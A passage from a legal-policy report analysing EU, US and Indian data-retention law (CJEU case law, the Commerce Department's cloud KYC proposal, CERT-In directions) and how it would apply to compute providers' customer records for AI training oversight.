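The Court allowed the unit to keep every passenger's data for the first six months, including data on people whom nobody suspects, because the unit needs to search the records for suspects it does not yet know about (paragraph 255). After that, if the government's checks and any other circumstances have revealed no objective sign of risk, the Court sees no longer even an indirect connection between a passenger's data and the fight against terrorism or serious crime (paragraph 257). If there is such a sign, for example a match that an official has verified, the unit may keep that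 passenger's data for the full five years (paragraphs 259 and 260).

The law sets a short retention period for everyone, and evidence about a particular person extends it. If a traveller's booking data reach the unit on 1 March 2027 and nothing suspicious turns up, the legal basis for keeping the data ends on 1 September 2027. If an official verifies a match in June, the unit can keep the data until 1 March 2032.

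The Court found that storing all passengers' data beyond six months went further than strictly necessary (paragraph 258), even though the directive required names to be masked after that point. The unit could reverse the masking, and storing so much data still carried a risk of misuse. A deletion schedule that only hides names after some months may therefore be inadequate for people who have no connection with the purpose of keeping the records.

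In the same judgment, the CJEU held that the unit cannot itself approve access to the masked records, because it works too closely with the police and other authorities that want the data (paragraphs 245 to 247). A state also may not put the records into a single database that officials can consult for other purposes (paragraph 235).

The Court accepted six months for passenger data but found four weeks too long for phone locations, and it did not compare the two periods. The reason for the difference is not obvious, because in both cases the state kept data on people who were not under suspicion and the Court called the interference serious. It is probably partly because the ePrivacy Directive makes storage of communications data an exception, whereas the passenger directive is meant to collect records for checks. Phone records also cover much more of daily life than flights do. The passenger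 ruling therefore doesn't establish six months as a safe period for other kinds of data.

### Separate storage in *La Quadrature du Net II*

Under the 2020 rules, a state could require general retention of IP addresses for serious crime but not for minor offences. This was a problem for the French system against illegal file sharing, known as Hadopi after the authority that ran it. *Mass surveillance of telecommunications Document Pool*, a page by the digital rights network EDRi, describes how the system works. Copyright holders report IP addresses from which someone has shared their films or music. The authority then sends internet providers automated requests for the customers' names and contact details. It warns a customer twice and turns to legal action at the third violation.

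On 30 April 2024, the CJEU allowed such a system, under conditions, in *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024) (C-470/21), usually called *La Quadrature du Net II*. All the judges sat together, which happens only in exceptionally important cases, according to EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025).

The Court now accepts that keeping everyone's IP addresses is not always a serious interference. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, whether it is serious depends on whether the state can rule out combining the addresses with other data to build a precise picture of someone's life. The state must guarantee a "genuinely watertight separation" between the categories of data that a company keeps, and have the reliability of this separation reviewed regularly. If it does, the addresses can be kept to fight ordinary crime.

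A provider might keep customers' names in one system, a log of who had which IP address in another, and location data in a third. When the authority asks who used an address to share a film on a certain evening, the provider can look up the name. But an employee or official should not be able to use the same systems to find out where that customer was or what else they did online.

The conditions on access follow the same reasoning. If a request reveals only the name of the person using an IP address, and officials must keep it confidential and may not track the person, a court need not approve the request beforehand. Repeated requests about the same person could eventually let the authority draw precise conclusions about their private life, so a court or independent body must review the request before the authority reaches that point.

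### The dispute over how far the 2024 ruling reaches

Legal scholars disagree about the importance of this judgment. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that some regard it as a reversal of the earlier case law, others see a refinement, and a third group thinks it applies only in its own context. M. Maurer and E. Tuchtfeld argue that the Court underestimated the interference and paid too little attention to less intrusive alternatives, so legislators should use the ruling as a model only with care, if at all. M. Rojszczak considers the interference serious because authorities may draw inferences by combining the IP addresses with other information. He also doubts that the IP addresses of people who use Tor, a network that hides its users' identity, are harmless data.

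Joachim Herrmann, the Bavarian interior minister, defends the Court's assessment, arguing that the threats facing Europe have changed and that preservation orders are no substitute for keeping IP addresses. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, accepts the ruling but stated in November 2024 that its reasoning on IP addresses cannot justify wider retention of traffic and location data.

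How broadly to read the 2024 ruling depends on how to measure the seriousness of an interference. In *SpaceNet* the Court looked at the risk that a category of data generally carries. In 2024 it also looked at how companies store the data, and found that keeping it separate from other records can reduce the risk. It is hard to see why this should matter only for IP addresses, which favours a broad reading. But separation reduces the risk more for some data than for others. An IP address without other records reveals little about its user, whereas a few weeks of locations from one phone can reveal a home, a workplace and perhaps a place of worship, even if the company stores them separately.

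Europol, Eurojust and a high-level group set up by the Commission suggest that providers also keep port numbers, which help distinguish customers who share an IP address. EDRi warns that this could make the interference serious again.

### Advocate General Szpunar's opinion of September 2026

The CJEU has had a chance to settle the matter in a Belgian case, *Académie Fiscale and Others* (C-661/24). Belgium passed a new retention law in 2022 after its Constitutional Court had annulled several provisions of the previous one. Among other things, the new law makes companies keep certain traffic and location data to combat fraud, malicious use of the network and security breaches. The Constitutional Court received five actions challenging the law and asked the CJEU whether it complies with EU law.

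In an opinion of 3 September 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar proposed extending the 2024 reasoning to all traffic and location data, according to the CJEU press release *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). A state could then require general retention for any purpose in the ePrivacy Directive, including fighting ordinary crime. It would have to ensure that companies keep the categories of data strictly separate throughout the retention period, so that nobody can combine them to draw precise conclusions about users' private lives. It would also have to limit retention to what is strictly necessary.

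Szpunar's proposal would be a considerable change because it would let a storage safeguard compensate for keeping everyone's data. In 2016 and 2022, the Court refused to let strict access rules or short retention periods do so. Supporters can reply that separating the categories of data, unlike an access rule, reduces what the stored data can reveal. This is convincing only if the separation holds against insiders and attackers as well as official requests, and if no category is revealing by itself.

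Even on this more permissive view, Szpunar considers several of the Belgian rules incompatible with EU law. They cover a very broad set of data and do not require technical arrangements that would truly separate the categories. They also give companies too much discretion, because in some circumstances companies can decide which data they need to keep and can extend the retention period. He concludes that the law is not clear and precise enough. A rule that told compute providers to keep records "for as long as necessary", the phrase Heim and colleagues found in current practice, could be criticized for the same reason.

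Szpunar adds that a national court cannot keep unlawful retention rules in force for a transitional period, because only the CJEU can limit the temporal effects of its interpretation. The judges began deliberating the day he delivered his opinion and may have ruled since, which is worth checking before drafting a retention rule.

### Retention periods in the member states

National laws have followed the case law unevenly. Eurojust's *The effect of Court of Justice of the European Union case-law* (2024) draws on answers from representatives of all 27 member states. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal's account of the report, half of the states had changed their laws or introduced new measures to meet the Court's requirements, but many still had laws that did not satisfy its test for targeting.

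Their 2026 briefing compares the periods in ten states:

| State | Retention period for telecom data |
|---|---|
| Austria | No general duty |
| Estonia | 12 months for specified identity, traffic and location data |
| France | 1 to 5 years, depending on the type of data, with different starting events |
| Germany | Identity data for the length of the contract and one year afterwards; other duties not applied |
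| Ireland | 1 year by default, up to 2 years for some categories; at most 12 months for telephone and internet metadata, and only under a High Court order for national security |
| Italy | 24 months for telephone traffic, 12 months for internet traffic, 30 days for unanswered calls; in practice 72 months for organised crime and terrorism |
| Poland | 12 months for specified identity, traffic and location data |
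| Portugal | 1 year for basic identity data and IP addresses; traffic and location data only if strictly necessary and a court has authorised it |
| Slovenia | No general duty |
| Spain | 12 months, which the government can change by regulation to between 6 months and 2 years |

Italy has both the shortest and the longest period in the table. Its 30-day period for unanswered calls would have been unlawful under the Data Retention Directive, and is an example of the differentiation that the Court found lacking in 2014. But the 72-month period for organised crime and terrorism largely removes that differentiation for other calls and internet traffic, because a company cannot know which records a future terrorism investigation will need and so has to keep all of them for six years.

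The Italian data protection authority considers this disproportionate, but Italy's Court of Cassation has repeatedly upheld it, reasoning that the law limits the duration and gives judges control over access. Mildebrath and González Vidal call the example controversial. The Italian court's reasons look weak after *SpaceNet*, where the CJEU rejected both even though the retention periods were far shorter.

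Germany's rule for identity data is easier to reconcile with the case law. The retention period starts when the customer leaves, as it does in the regulations under the British Act of 2014. The federal government has also proposed that internet access providers keep IP addresses and certain port numbers for three months. The previous government preferred to rely on preservation orders instead of requiring general retention.

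### The planned EU law

The European Commission has been preparing a common retention law since its high-level group recommended one. It collected evidence and ran a public consultation between May and September 2025. It planned to finish an impact assessment in the first quarter of 2026 and suggested that a proposal could follow by the end of June. In July 2026, González Vidal and Mildebrath reported that the assessment's results had not appeared and that a proposal had become less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations.

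Most governments support common rules or are open to them. They favour a directive that sets minimum requirements and leaves the details to each state. Most want data kept for about one year, and never less than six months. Some would allow longer periods for complex investigations or serious crimes, while others would set only a minimum. Police forces mostly ask for data from the past year, but some want longer periods for offences that are often discovered late, such as fraud and cybercrime.

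The governments agree less on how closely to follow the Court. Slovakia complains that the case law favours privacy over the rights of crime victims. France has long contested the Court's interpretation, although its Council of State moved closer to that interpretation in a recent judgment on IP addresses and copyright. Germany has traditionally insisted on compliance with the Charter.

In the 2025 survey by the Council presidency, the states that responded proposed a graduated system instead of firmly committing to targeting. The system would combine limits on data categories and retention periods with strict access rules and strong security. Much of this is good practice, but for traffic and location data it relies on the same safeguards that the Court found insufficient to justify the German law in *SpaceNet*. The Meijers Committee, a group of legal experts, makes the same objection to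 some high-level group members' suggestion that the law should target access instead of retention. Szpunar's approach would give the governments a better argument if they also kept the data strictly separated.

Many governments would also like to take retention for national security out of EU law. This would free them from some of the EU Court's conditions, but probably not from outside review. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, has reviewed several national retention laws. It requires general retention to have safeguards equivalent to those for secret surveillance.

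The European Data Protection Board welcomes the idea of a common law if it strictly follows the CJEU's case law. EDRi opposes any new duty to keep traffic and location data beyond what companies need to provide the service or bill for it. It argues that the police already have access to plenty of data and that too little evidence shows retention improves investigations. It wants the Commission to act against states whose laws ignore the judgments. It also points to the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which since 18 August 2026 has let authorities in one state order a provider in another to hand over or preserve data. The high-level group replies that such an order is useful only if the provider still has the data.

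Telecom companies want the states to reimburse their retention costs. Microsoft supports an EU-wide law limited to basic subscriber information and traffic data that providers already store. It suggests that smaller companies and those that serve business customers may need exemptions. The high-level group, by contrast, wants the law to cover service providers "of any kind" that could supply electronic evidence, which might include cloud companies. The European Data Protection Board warns that such a wide duty could amount to mass surveillance.

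## Whether the rulings apply to compute customer records

The telecom judgments do not directly bind compute providers. Since 2016 the Court has decided such cases under the ePrivacy Directive, which covers publicly available electronic communications services. Renting out processors is not normally such a service. But in 2020 the Court extended its reasoning to hosting companies under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and many compute customer records contain personal data. The protection a record gets therefore depends on what it reveals and about whom.

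### From the ePrivacy Directive to the GDPR

The European Electronic Communications Code of 2018 recognises three kinds of electronic communications service: internet access, services through which people communicate with one another, and services that consist wholly or mainly in carrying signals. A customer who rents a thousand chips pays for computation, and sending data to the chips and getting results back is incidental to that.

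The Court took a similar view of Gmail. In June 2019, in a dispute between Google and Germany's telecom regulator, it decided that webmail was not an electronic communications service, according to *The Gmail judgment of the Court of Justice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird. Google took part in sending the messages, but mostly other companies carried the signals across the internet. The Code has since extended the definition to services for communication between people, including webmail, but not to computing. A company that sells both email and chip rental has to follow the directive for the email.

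*La Quadrature du Net I*, a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, involved hosting companies. According to eucrim's *Case C-512/18*, the parties on one side were French Data Network, La Quadrature du Net and a federation of non-profit internet providers. One of the disputed rules required hosts to keep data identifying anyone who helped create content on their servers, including names, postal addresses and payment details. A compute provider's identity records contain much the same information. The Court noted in paragraph 71 that the French Council of State thought this duty fell outside the ePrivacy Directive because the directive covers only public communications services.

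The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the directive governs the duty if it covers the service, and that the GDPR governs it otherwise (paragraph 202). Which law applied made little difference to the outcome. Article 23 of the GDPR lets states restrict data protection rights by law for aims such as public security and the prosecution of crime, and the Court held that its reasoning on telecom data applies there with the necessary changes (paragraph 211). Read with the Charter, Article 23 therefore prohibits laws that make hosts retain personal data relating to their services "generally and indiscriminately" (operative part of the judgment).

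A compute provider may not be a host in this sense. The French duty applied to companies that store content for the public, whereas a customer who trains a model may publish nothing. But the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 counts cloud computing among hosting services, and Article 23 of the GDPR applies to any company that handles personal data, so a government would gain little by arguing that a compute provider is not a host.

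The Court applied its telecom reasoning as a whole to hosts, without examining each class of their data, so the exceptions presumably apply too. Otherwise a state could make a telephone company keep every customer's name and address but could not require the same of a cloud company, which would be strange. Later changes in the telecom rules would probably also apply to hosts. For example, if the CJEU adopts Advocate General Szpunar's proposal on strictly separated data, a state might be able to make hosts keep connection logs.

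### Storage limitation and the SCHUFA judgment

The retention judgments concern duties that states impose. A provider that decides for itself how long to keep a record must follow the storage limitation rule in Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, which allows it to keep personal data in a form that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary" for its purposes. The rule sets no fixed period, so the provider must know what each record is for, and under Article 5(2) it must be able to show that it still needs the record. The limit no longer applies once the data is truly anonymous.

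If a law orders the provider to keep a record, complying with that law is itself a purpose for keeping it. The provider can then keep the record for the required period without breaking Article 5(1)(e), but Article 6(3) requires the law itself to be proportionate. A dispute over a long statutory period is therefore about the legislature's reasons for it rather than the provider's conduct.

In December 2023, the Court ruled on how long a private company, Germany's largest credit agency SCHUFA, could keep personal data (C-26/22 and C-64/22). German courts had released two people from their remaining debts after insolvency proceedings. The public insolvency register deletes the record of such a release after six months, but SCHUFA had copied it and kept it for three years, following an industry code of conduct.

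The Court held that SCHUFA could not keep the information longer than the public register did. The German legislature had decided that after six months a debtor's interest in returning to economic life outweighs other people's interest in knowing about the insolvency. The information would no doubt still have been useful to lenders in the second year, but that did not justify keeping it. The code of conduct could not justify a longer period than the GDPR allows either. The Court left the German court to decide whether SCHUFA could hold its own copy even during the six months.

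The Court relied on the GDPR's rules on lawful processing and legitimate interests (Articles 5(1)(a) and 6(1)(f)), not on storage limitation. The case still shows how storage that is lawful at first can become unlawful over time. It also suggests that compute providers could not make a five-year period lawful merely by agreeing on it in a voluntary code.

The parallel is closest if a law sets a maximum retention period. Suppose a law required providers to delete customers' names two years after the account closed, because former customers should not have to fear an investigation indefinitely. A provider that kept the names for five years to help investigators would be in much the same position as SCHUFA. If two years were a minimum, the legislature would not have decided that the interest in keeping the data ends after two years, and the provider could try to show that it needed to keep the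 names longer.

### What the records reveal and how many people they cover

The Court objected to general telecom retention partly because records of calls and locations reveal a person's habits, movements and social circle. A billing record showing that an account rented 512 chips from 3 to 19 March reveals none of these. If an individual rents chips by the second, a year of starting and stopping times might show working hours and holidays, but that is much less than a phone's locations reveal.

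The Court's lenient treatment of identity data covers names and addresses, but identity records also include IP addresses, login locations and cookies. A year of login locations can show where an employee lives and travels, so a retention rule should treat login data separately from names and addresses.

Telemetry about power draw or chip utilisation normally contains little information about anyone's private life. Network measurements can contain more, because they may include the addresses of people who use a service running on the rented machines.

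A duty to keep workload content would be harder to defend than the 2006 directive, because the directive excluded content. Training data may also contain information about many people who never dealt with the provider.

Retaining compute customer records would also affect far fewer people than telecom retention does, because nearly everyone uses a phone but few people rent AI chips. Heim and colleagues argue that oversight through compute providers limits regulation to a small set of customers at the frontier, whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A retention duty that began only at that level would look much more like targeted retention, because the law would contain an objective criterion, as *SpaceNet* requires, and that criterion would keep the group small in practice. The state would still have to connect large training runs with a sufficiently serious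 threat, for instance by showing that models of that size can help people carry out cyberattacks.

This argument doesn't work for a duty to keep every customer's records. Retention is general when nothing connects the people whose records are kept with the aim of keeping them, even if there are only a few thousand of them. Airline passengers are perhaps a better comparison than phone users because, like compute customers, they are only part of the population and choose to use a particular service. If the six-month limit for passengers is a guide, the risk that a customer has split a large job between small accounts could more easily justify keeping everyone's records for a short period than for a long one.

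The purpose of keeping the records also matters, because the Court ranks purposes by importance. A state could probably require providers to keep records of chip-hours to check whether a developer has complied with an AI law, but it would need a more serious purpose to make them keep a year of login locations.

### Companies and the people behind them

Most large compute customers are companies, and the Charter protects companies' data much less than individuals' data. The leading case is *Volker und Markus Schecke and Eifert* (C-92/09 and C-93/09), which the Court decided in November 2010. EU rules required states to publish the names of everyone who received certain farm subsidies and how much each received. One applicant was a farming partnership named after its partners, and the other was an individual farmer.

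The Court held that a legal person can rely on Articles 7 and 8 against such identification only if its official name identifies one or more natural persons (paragraph 53). The partnership met this condition, but the Court still upheld the publication rules for legal persons, striking them down only for individuals. It reasoned that companies already have heavier duties to publish information about themselves, and that checking every company name for a natural person would place an unreasonable burden on authorities (paragraph 87).

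The GDPR likewise does not cover data about legal persons, including their name, legal form and contact details (recital 14). Heim and colleagues' point about corporate customers is therefore strong for billing records but weaker for identity records, because companies act through people. In April 2025 the Court confirmed that the name, signature and contact details of someone who represents a company are personal data (C-710/23). In November 2022 it struck down a rule that gave the general public access to registers of companies' beneficial owners, because this seriously interfered with the owners' private lives (C-37/20 and C-601/20). Keeping such data in a provider's files is less intrusive than publishing it, but the know-your-customer lists that Egan and Heim proposed would contain more, including home addresses and government identity numbers.

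EU law also protects companies against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention by public authorities, and Article 16 of the Charter recognises their freedom to conduct a business. An AI developer may care a great deal about hiding its chip-hours, because a competitor could use them to infer how large its next model will be. These interests support secure storage, strict limits on access and perhaps a shorter retention period, but they do not trigger the strict review that the Court applied to the population's phone records.

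A national law covering only company data might also escape the Charter altogether, because the Charter binds states only when they implement EU law. The GDPR provides the link to EU law for personal data. For a company's chip-hours, the link might have to come from the EU's economic freedoms, such as the freedom to provide services across borders. Legal scholars disagree about a similar argument for national security retention. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite Mayer, Schlikker, Bäcker and Moini, and Boehm and Cole as supporting the view that retention schemes restrict these freedoms and must therefore respect EU fundamental rights, while Ewer and Thienel reject it. The problem would not arise for a retention rule in an EU regulation, because the Charter always binds the EU's own institutions.

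### Four customers

A frontier laboratory with several hundred employees might rent tens of thousands of chips for a few months. Its billing records and most of its telemetry are company data, so a duty to keep them for several years would mainly raise concerns about cost and confidentiality. The personal data are the details of directors, owners and the engineers who log in. An investigator needs the names of those responsible for the account, but the need for a log of where each engineer was each working day is less obvious.

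**A three-person company named after its founder.** Suppose Ana Kovač and two employees run Kovač Robotics, which rents eight chips. Under *Schecke* the company can rely on Articles 7 and 8 because its name identifies her, but the legislature may still treat it like other companies. In practice its records reveal more about individuals than the laboratory's do. Even if the provider replaces the employees' names with "user 2" and "user 3", anyone who knows the company can probably work out who they are. If Kovač traded under her own name without forming a company, she would be a natural person and the GDPR would fully protect her.

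**A researcher who rents one chip.** The researcher's identity and billing records are all personal data, and they have very little connection with large training runs. An Nvidia H100, a widely rented AI chip, can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second of the kind typically used in training, or roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. It would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and a chip five times as fast would need more than 600. The researcher's account could in theory be one of many used together for a large run, but finishing such a run in three months would take over 12,000 H100s at full speed. A state could still require the provider to keep the researcher's name and address under the lenient rules for identity data, but it would struggle to justify a long general duty to keep the usage history of all such customers.

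**A hosting customer with end users.** This case is the closest to telecom retention. A company runs an online counselling service on rented machines, and the provider's network logs record the IP addresses of the people who connect and when they connect. Although the customer is a company, the people in the logs are individuals who may never have heard of the provider, and their use of the service may itself be sensitive. If many popular services run on the same provider's machines, the logs can cover a large part of the population.

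When the service ends, the provider must delete or return the personal data it handled on the customer's behalf, unless a law requires storage (Article 28(3)(g) of the GDPR). The provider can also avoid much of the problem with its own network logs. To tell a training run from a public service, it could keep hourly traffic volumes and a count of outside addresses, and discard the addresses.

The table shows whether a law could probably require providers to keep each class of record for all customers of a given kind. No court has ruled on most of these combinations. A "yes" applies only if the law has a legitimate aim, a justified retention period and proper security.

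| Class of record | Frontier laboratory | Three-person company | Researcher with one chip | Hosting customer with end users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity records: names, addresses, owners | Yes, with safeguards for owners and staff | Yes, with safeguards for owners and staff | Yes, with safeguards | Yes, with safeguards for owners and staff |
| Identity records: IP addresses at login | Yes, for serious crime or security; for lesser aims only with strict separation | Same | Same | Same for the customer's staff |
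| Identity records: detailed location history | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Billing records | Yes | Yes | Doubtful beyond a short period | Yes |
| Telemetry | Yes, if it concerns only machines | Yes, if it concerns only machines | Doubtful beyond a short period | No, if it shows which end users connected and when; yes for totals |
| Workload content | Very hard to justify | Very hard to justify | Very hard to justify | Very hard to justify |

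The "doubtful" entries do not rule out targeted retention. If a researcher's account belongs to a group of accounts that appear to be working on the same job, the provider has an objective reason to treat it differently from accounts outside the group.

### Hosting and cloud services in the planned EU law

A future EU retention law might explicitly cover cloud companies. Most member states want the broadest possible scope, according to the Council of the European Union's *Future rules on data retention in the European Union* (2025), the Danish presidency's summary of their views. The services they named include hosting, file sharing and cloud storage, along with payment services, cryptocurrency traders, food delivery, gaming platforms and car manufacturers. Some of these have little to do with communication, so the proposed scope extends well beyond the telephone operators covered in 2006.

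Chip rental does not appear on the list, but the law could still cover it. heise online's *Data Retention* notes that several states want the law to cover at least the same services as the e-Evidence Regulation, which already applies to hosting providers. That regulation covers services that store or process data for users if storage is a defining component of the service. A cloud account with disks for training data and saved models probably meets this condition. A provider that rents out bare processors and leaves storage to the customer could argue that its service does not.

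Even if the law covered compute providers, it might not require them to keep the records an investigator needs. Most states want it to cover at least the data that identify a user, such as subscriber details and IP addresses, as well as traffic and location data, but not content. The Council of the European Union summary does not mention chip-hours. A rule written in these terms would preserve the identity behind an account but not the record of how much compute the account used.

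However, there is less need to force compute providers to create billing data. Telecom companies often do not keep call records for customers with unlimited calls, because they do not need them for billing. Compute providers need billing records whatever pricing they use.

According to González Vidal and Mildebrath, Microsoft wants retention duties only for investigating and prosecuting serious crime, and suggests exempting smaller companies and business-to-business providers where the duties are disproportionate. These exemptions make sense for a law about communications. A company that hosts another firm's payroll system holds little evidence of who called whom, and the police can often ask the firm itself. But a broad business-to-business exemption would exclude most of the compute customers who matter, since almost all the organisations that train very large models are businesses. An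 exemption for small providers could also attract customers who want to avoid attention. If the EU adopts these exemptions, any duty to keep compute records would have to come from a separate law on AI or export control. That may be better anyway, since the legislature could then choose which records must be kept and set the threshold with training runs in mind.

The high-level group also wants providers to supply data in an intelligible form. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, EDRi objects that services such as Signal are designed so that keeping some metadata is technically impossible, and that a retention duty would therefore resemble a requirement to build a backdoor. Compute providers that sell confidential computing could raise the same objection if a retention duty extended to workload content.

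### US constitutional law

In the United States, the objection to making a company store its customers' records is much weaker. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, so constitutional disputes usually begin when the government obtains the data. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required banks to keep records of their customers' transactions. The case is a useful precedent for compute providers because Egan and Heim modelled their scheme on banking.

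In *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) distinguishes usage metrics from encrypted content. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) to the telephone numbers a person dials, because the phone company records them for its own business. Lu argues that, for the same reason, the amendment probably won't protect the amount of compute a customer buys, usage logs and similar details.

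Encrypted code and training data are different because customers who encrypt their data, or pay for confidential computing, have deliberately tried to keep the provider out. Lu compares this to locking a briefcase and cites two Supreme Court decisions that treated digital records as more sensitive than older kinds: *Riley v. California* (2014) on phone searches and *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) on phone location data. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create an expectation of privacy because it resembles writing in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment never protected. The usual reply is that an outsider can learn a language but cannot realistically guess a key. Lu acknowledges that courts have not settled whether customers have a reasonable expectation of privacy in data they store in the cloud.

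The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and those acting for it, so a provider's reasons for looking at data also matter. US law requires online platforms to report child abuse images that they find, and several appeals courts have held that this reporting duty does not make a platform a government agent if it searches voluntarily. A duty to search would be more likely to make it one. Lu concludes that a provider can report training runs it already knows about, but that courts might treat it as a government agent if it were legally required to inspect customers' training data. Metering chip-hours to bill customers plainly serves the provider's own business.

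Terms of service might defeat a customer's claim to privacy, but courts disagree. Some have held that users who accepted a provider's right to scan their files could not object when it did, and others that a general right of access is not enough to defeat the claim. In their terms, Amazon, Microsoft and Google leave customers in control of their data and do not say that they will monitor content for the police, which strengthens the customer's claim.

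Lu finds a similar division under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. A duty to disclose a customer's name, or the time and size of a training run, is probably lawful because the information is factual and uncontroversial. A duty to judge whether a customer's model could assist malicious activity is more doubtful because the provider would have to give an opinion. Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write decryption software would probably be compelled speech.

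Both legal systems therefore treat billing records similarly, and workload content too, but they differ on login data. American appeals courts have held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in an IP address, whereas the EU Court limits even the storage of IP addresses. The American position could change under *Carpenter*, in which the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of location records even though a phone company held them. A detailed history of where a customer's employees logged in would resemble those records more than a list of rented chips would.

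## Retention periods in existing and proposed rules

The US Constitution puts few limits on duties to store customer records, so it is mostly up to Congress and the agencies to decide how long the records must be kept. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers keep records of their foreign customers' identities for at least two years after an account closes. India has required five years since 2022, and American banking, export-control and sanctions rules require between five and ten. These periods are hard to compare because they start from different events. Most are also minimums, and the rules don't require the records to be deleted afterwards.

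### The US proposal for cloud providers

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January, would make US cloud providers verify who their foreign customers are. It covers companies, including resellers, that offer processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. The Department estimated that it would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, depending on how many telecom resellers also resell cloud services.

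Section 7.302(e) of the draft regulation lists what a provider would have to keep about each foreign customer and beneficial owner:

- the identifying information, which includes name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number, and the IP addresses used to access the account with the date and time of each access;
- a copy or description of any document the provider relied on;
- the methods and results of any other checks;
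- an explanation of how the provider resolved discrepancies.

These are all identity records. The list does not include the hardware a customer rented or the hours of use, so a provider could comply and still have no record of how much compute an account used. Section 7.308 of the proposal would have separately required providers to tell the government about large training runs by foreign customers.

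The draft regulation requires providers to keep records for at least two years after an account is closed or last accessed. The Department says law enforcement needs the records if it suspects that an account hosted malicious cyber activity. The Department called this a preliminary finding and gave no figures on how long such investigations take. The 2021 executive order behind the proposal says that foreign attackers move to new infrastructure and destroy evidence before officials can obtain it. That is a good reason to keep identity records after an account closes, but it doesn't show why two years is better than one or five.

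The wording also leaves unclear which event starts the retention period. Suppose a customer last logs in on 1 May 2025 but does not close the account until 2031. If the earlier date counts, the provider may delete the customer's identity records in May 2027, while the account is still open. The Department seems to have foreseen this, because it asked what should happen when a foreign person returns to an account after more than two years, and whether the provider should request the same details again. Adding "whichever is later" would solve the problem.

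The proposal sets no maximum retention period and no general duty to delete. The Department only asked whether it should require secure deletion standards for accounts that belong exclusively to Americans. The Department would exempt providers from the identification rules, and therefore from the two-year duty, if it approved their programmes for preventing abuse.

### Comments on the two-year period

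Many of the 21 responses to a 2021 consultation supported broad record-keeping duties. Industry associations and civil liberties groups were much more critical in 2024, although most objected to collecting the data at all and said little about the two-year retention period.

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024) is the clearest criticism of the retention period itself. The digital privacy advocacy group considered two years disproportionate because the duty would apply to all foreign customers, regardless of risk. It asked the Department to require less data for a shorter time, but did not propose a specific period. It also warned that the stored data would attract the kind of attackers the rule was meant to stop.

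The same comment identifies a gap in how the rule treats Americans. To show that a customer is American, a provider may have to inspect a passport or green card, and it will probably keep a copy in case the government audits its checks. But once it has verified that the customer and all beneficial owners are American, the rest of the rule no longer applies to the account, so the provider could keep the copy indefinitely without breaking the rule. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted providers to destroy such documents promptly after verification.

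Providers were worried about cost. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), most of whose members are small or medium-sized businesses, reported one member's estimate that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identification programme. Providers would also need secure systems to hold sensitive data for years after customers had left. The Coalition did not estimate the storage cost separately, so its figures do not show how much a provider would save by keeping records for one year instead of two.

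The Coalition asked the Department to withdraw the proposal, citing a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which found that collecting and retaining identity information was unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, added that attackers can lie about their identity or use stolen credentials. Both arguments are stronger against using identity checks to prevent attacks than against keeping the records, because the payment details and IP addresses stored with a false name might still lead to the person who used it.

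Other commenters objected to the number of people the rule would affect. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) argued that providers would have to collect and keep personal information on all customers to determine which ones are foreign. The Global Network Initiative warned in *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) that governments would order providers to hand over the stored data. Voci suggested covering only customers from "countries of concern", or at least exempting those from allied countries. Friedman (2024) reported in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* that Microsoft also wanted providers to collect less data.

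Both CCIA and the Center for Democracy & Technology saw a conflict with the GDPR. The Department had answered similar concerns by saying that the information was either unprotected or covered by an exemption. That answer is incomplete for customers whose data the GDPR protects. A legal duty can justify keeping personal data under Article 6(1)(c), but Article 6(3) recognises only duties under EU or member state law, so a provider could not use the American rule to justify keeping European customers' data. It would need another ground, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the customer's interests, which is harder to establish for two years of login times than for a name.

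### The proposal's status in late 2026

The proposal appears to be still pending. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy of the text.

The Commerce Department's proposed rule has lost part of its legal basis. The reports on training runs rested on the October 2023 executive order on AI, which a notice from the White House (2025) confirms has been revoked. The identity checks and the two-year retention period rest mainly on Executive Order 13984 of January 2021. A March 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) still lists that order among the measures taken under the national emergency on cyberattacks. The department could therefore probably still adopt the retention duty, but it would need a new legal basis for the training reports.

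### India's CERT-In directions

India's rules are already in force. CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, issued its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* on 28 April 2022, to take effect 60 days later. They set separate retention periods for customer data and logs.

Direction (v) applies to data centres, cloud providers, companies that rent out virtual private servers, and VPN services, which route a user's internet traffic through their own servers and so hide the user's IP address. They must keep customer data for five years after the customer's registration ends, or longer if another law requires it. The data include:

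- validated names, addresses and contact numbers;
- the period of hire, with dates;
- the IP addresses given to the customer, and the email address, IP address and time recorded at registration;
- the customer's purpose in hiring the service;
- the ownership pattern of the customer.

This list covers both domestic and foreign customers. It is somewhat more useful than the American list for reconstructing a training run because it includes the rental dates and stated purpose, though it doesn't include the type or number of chips.

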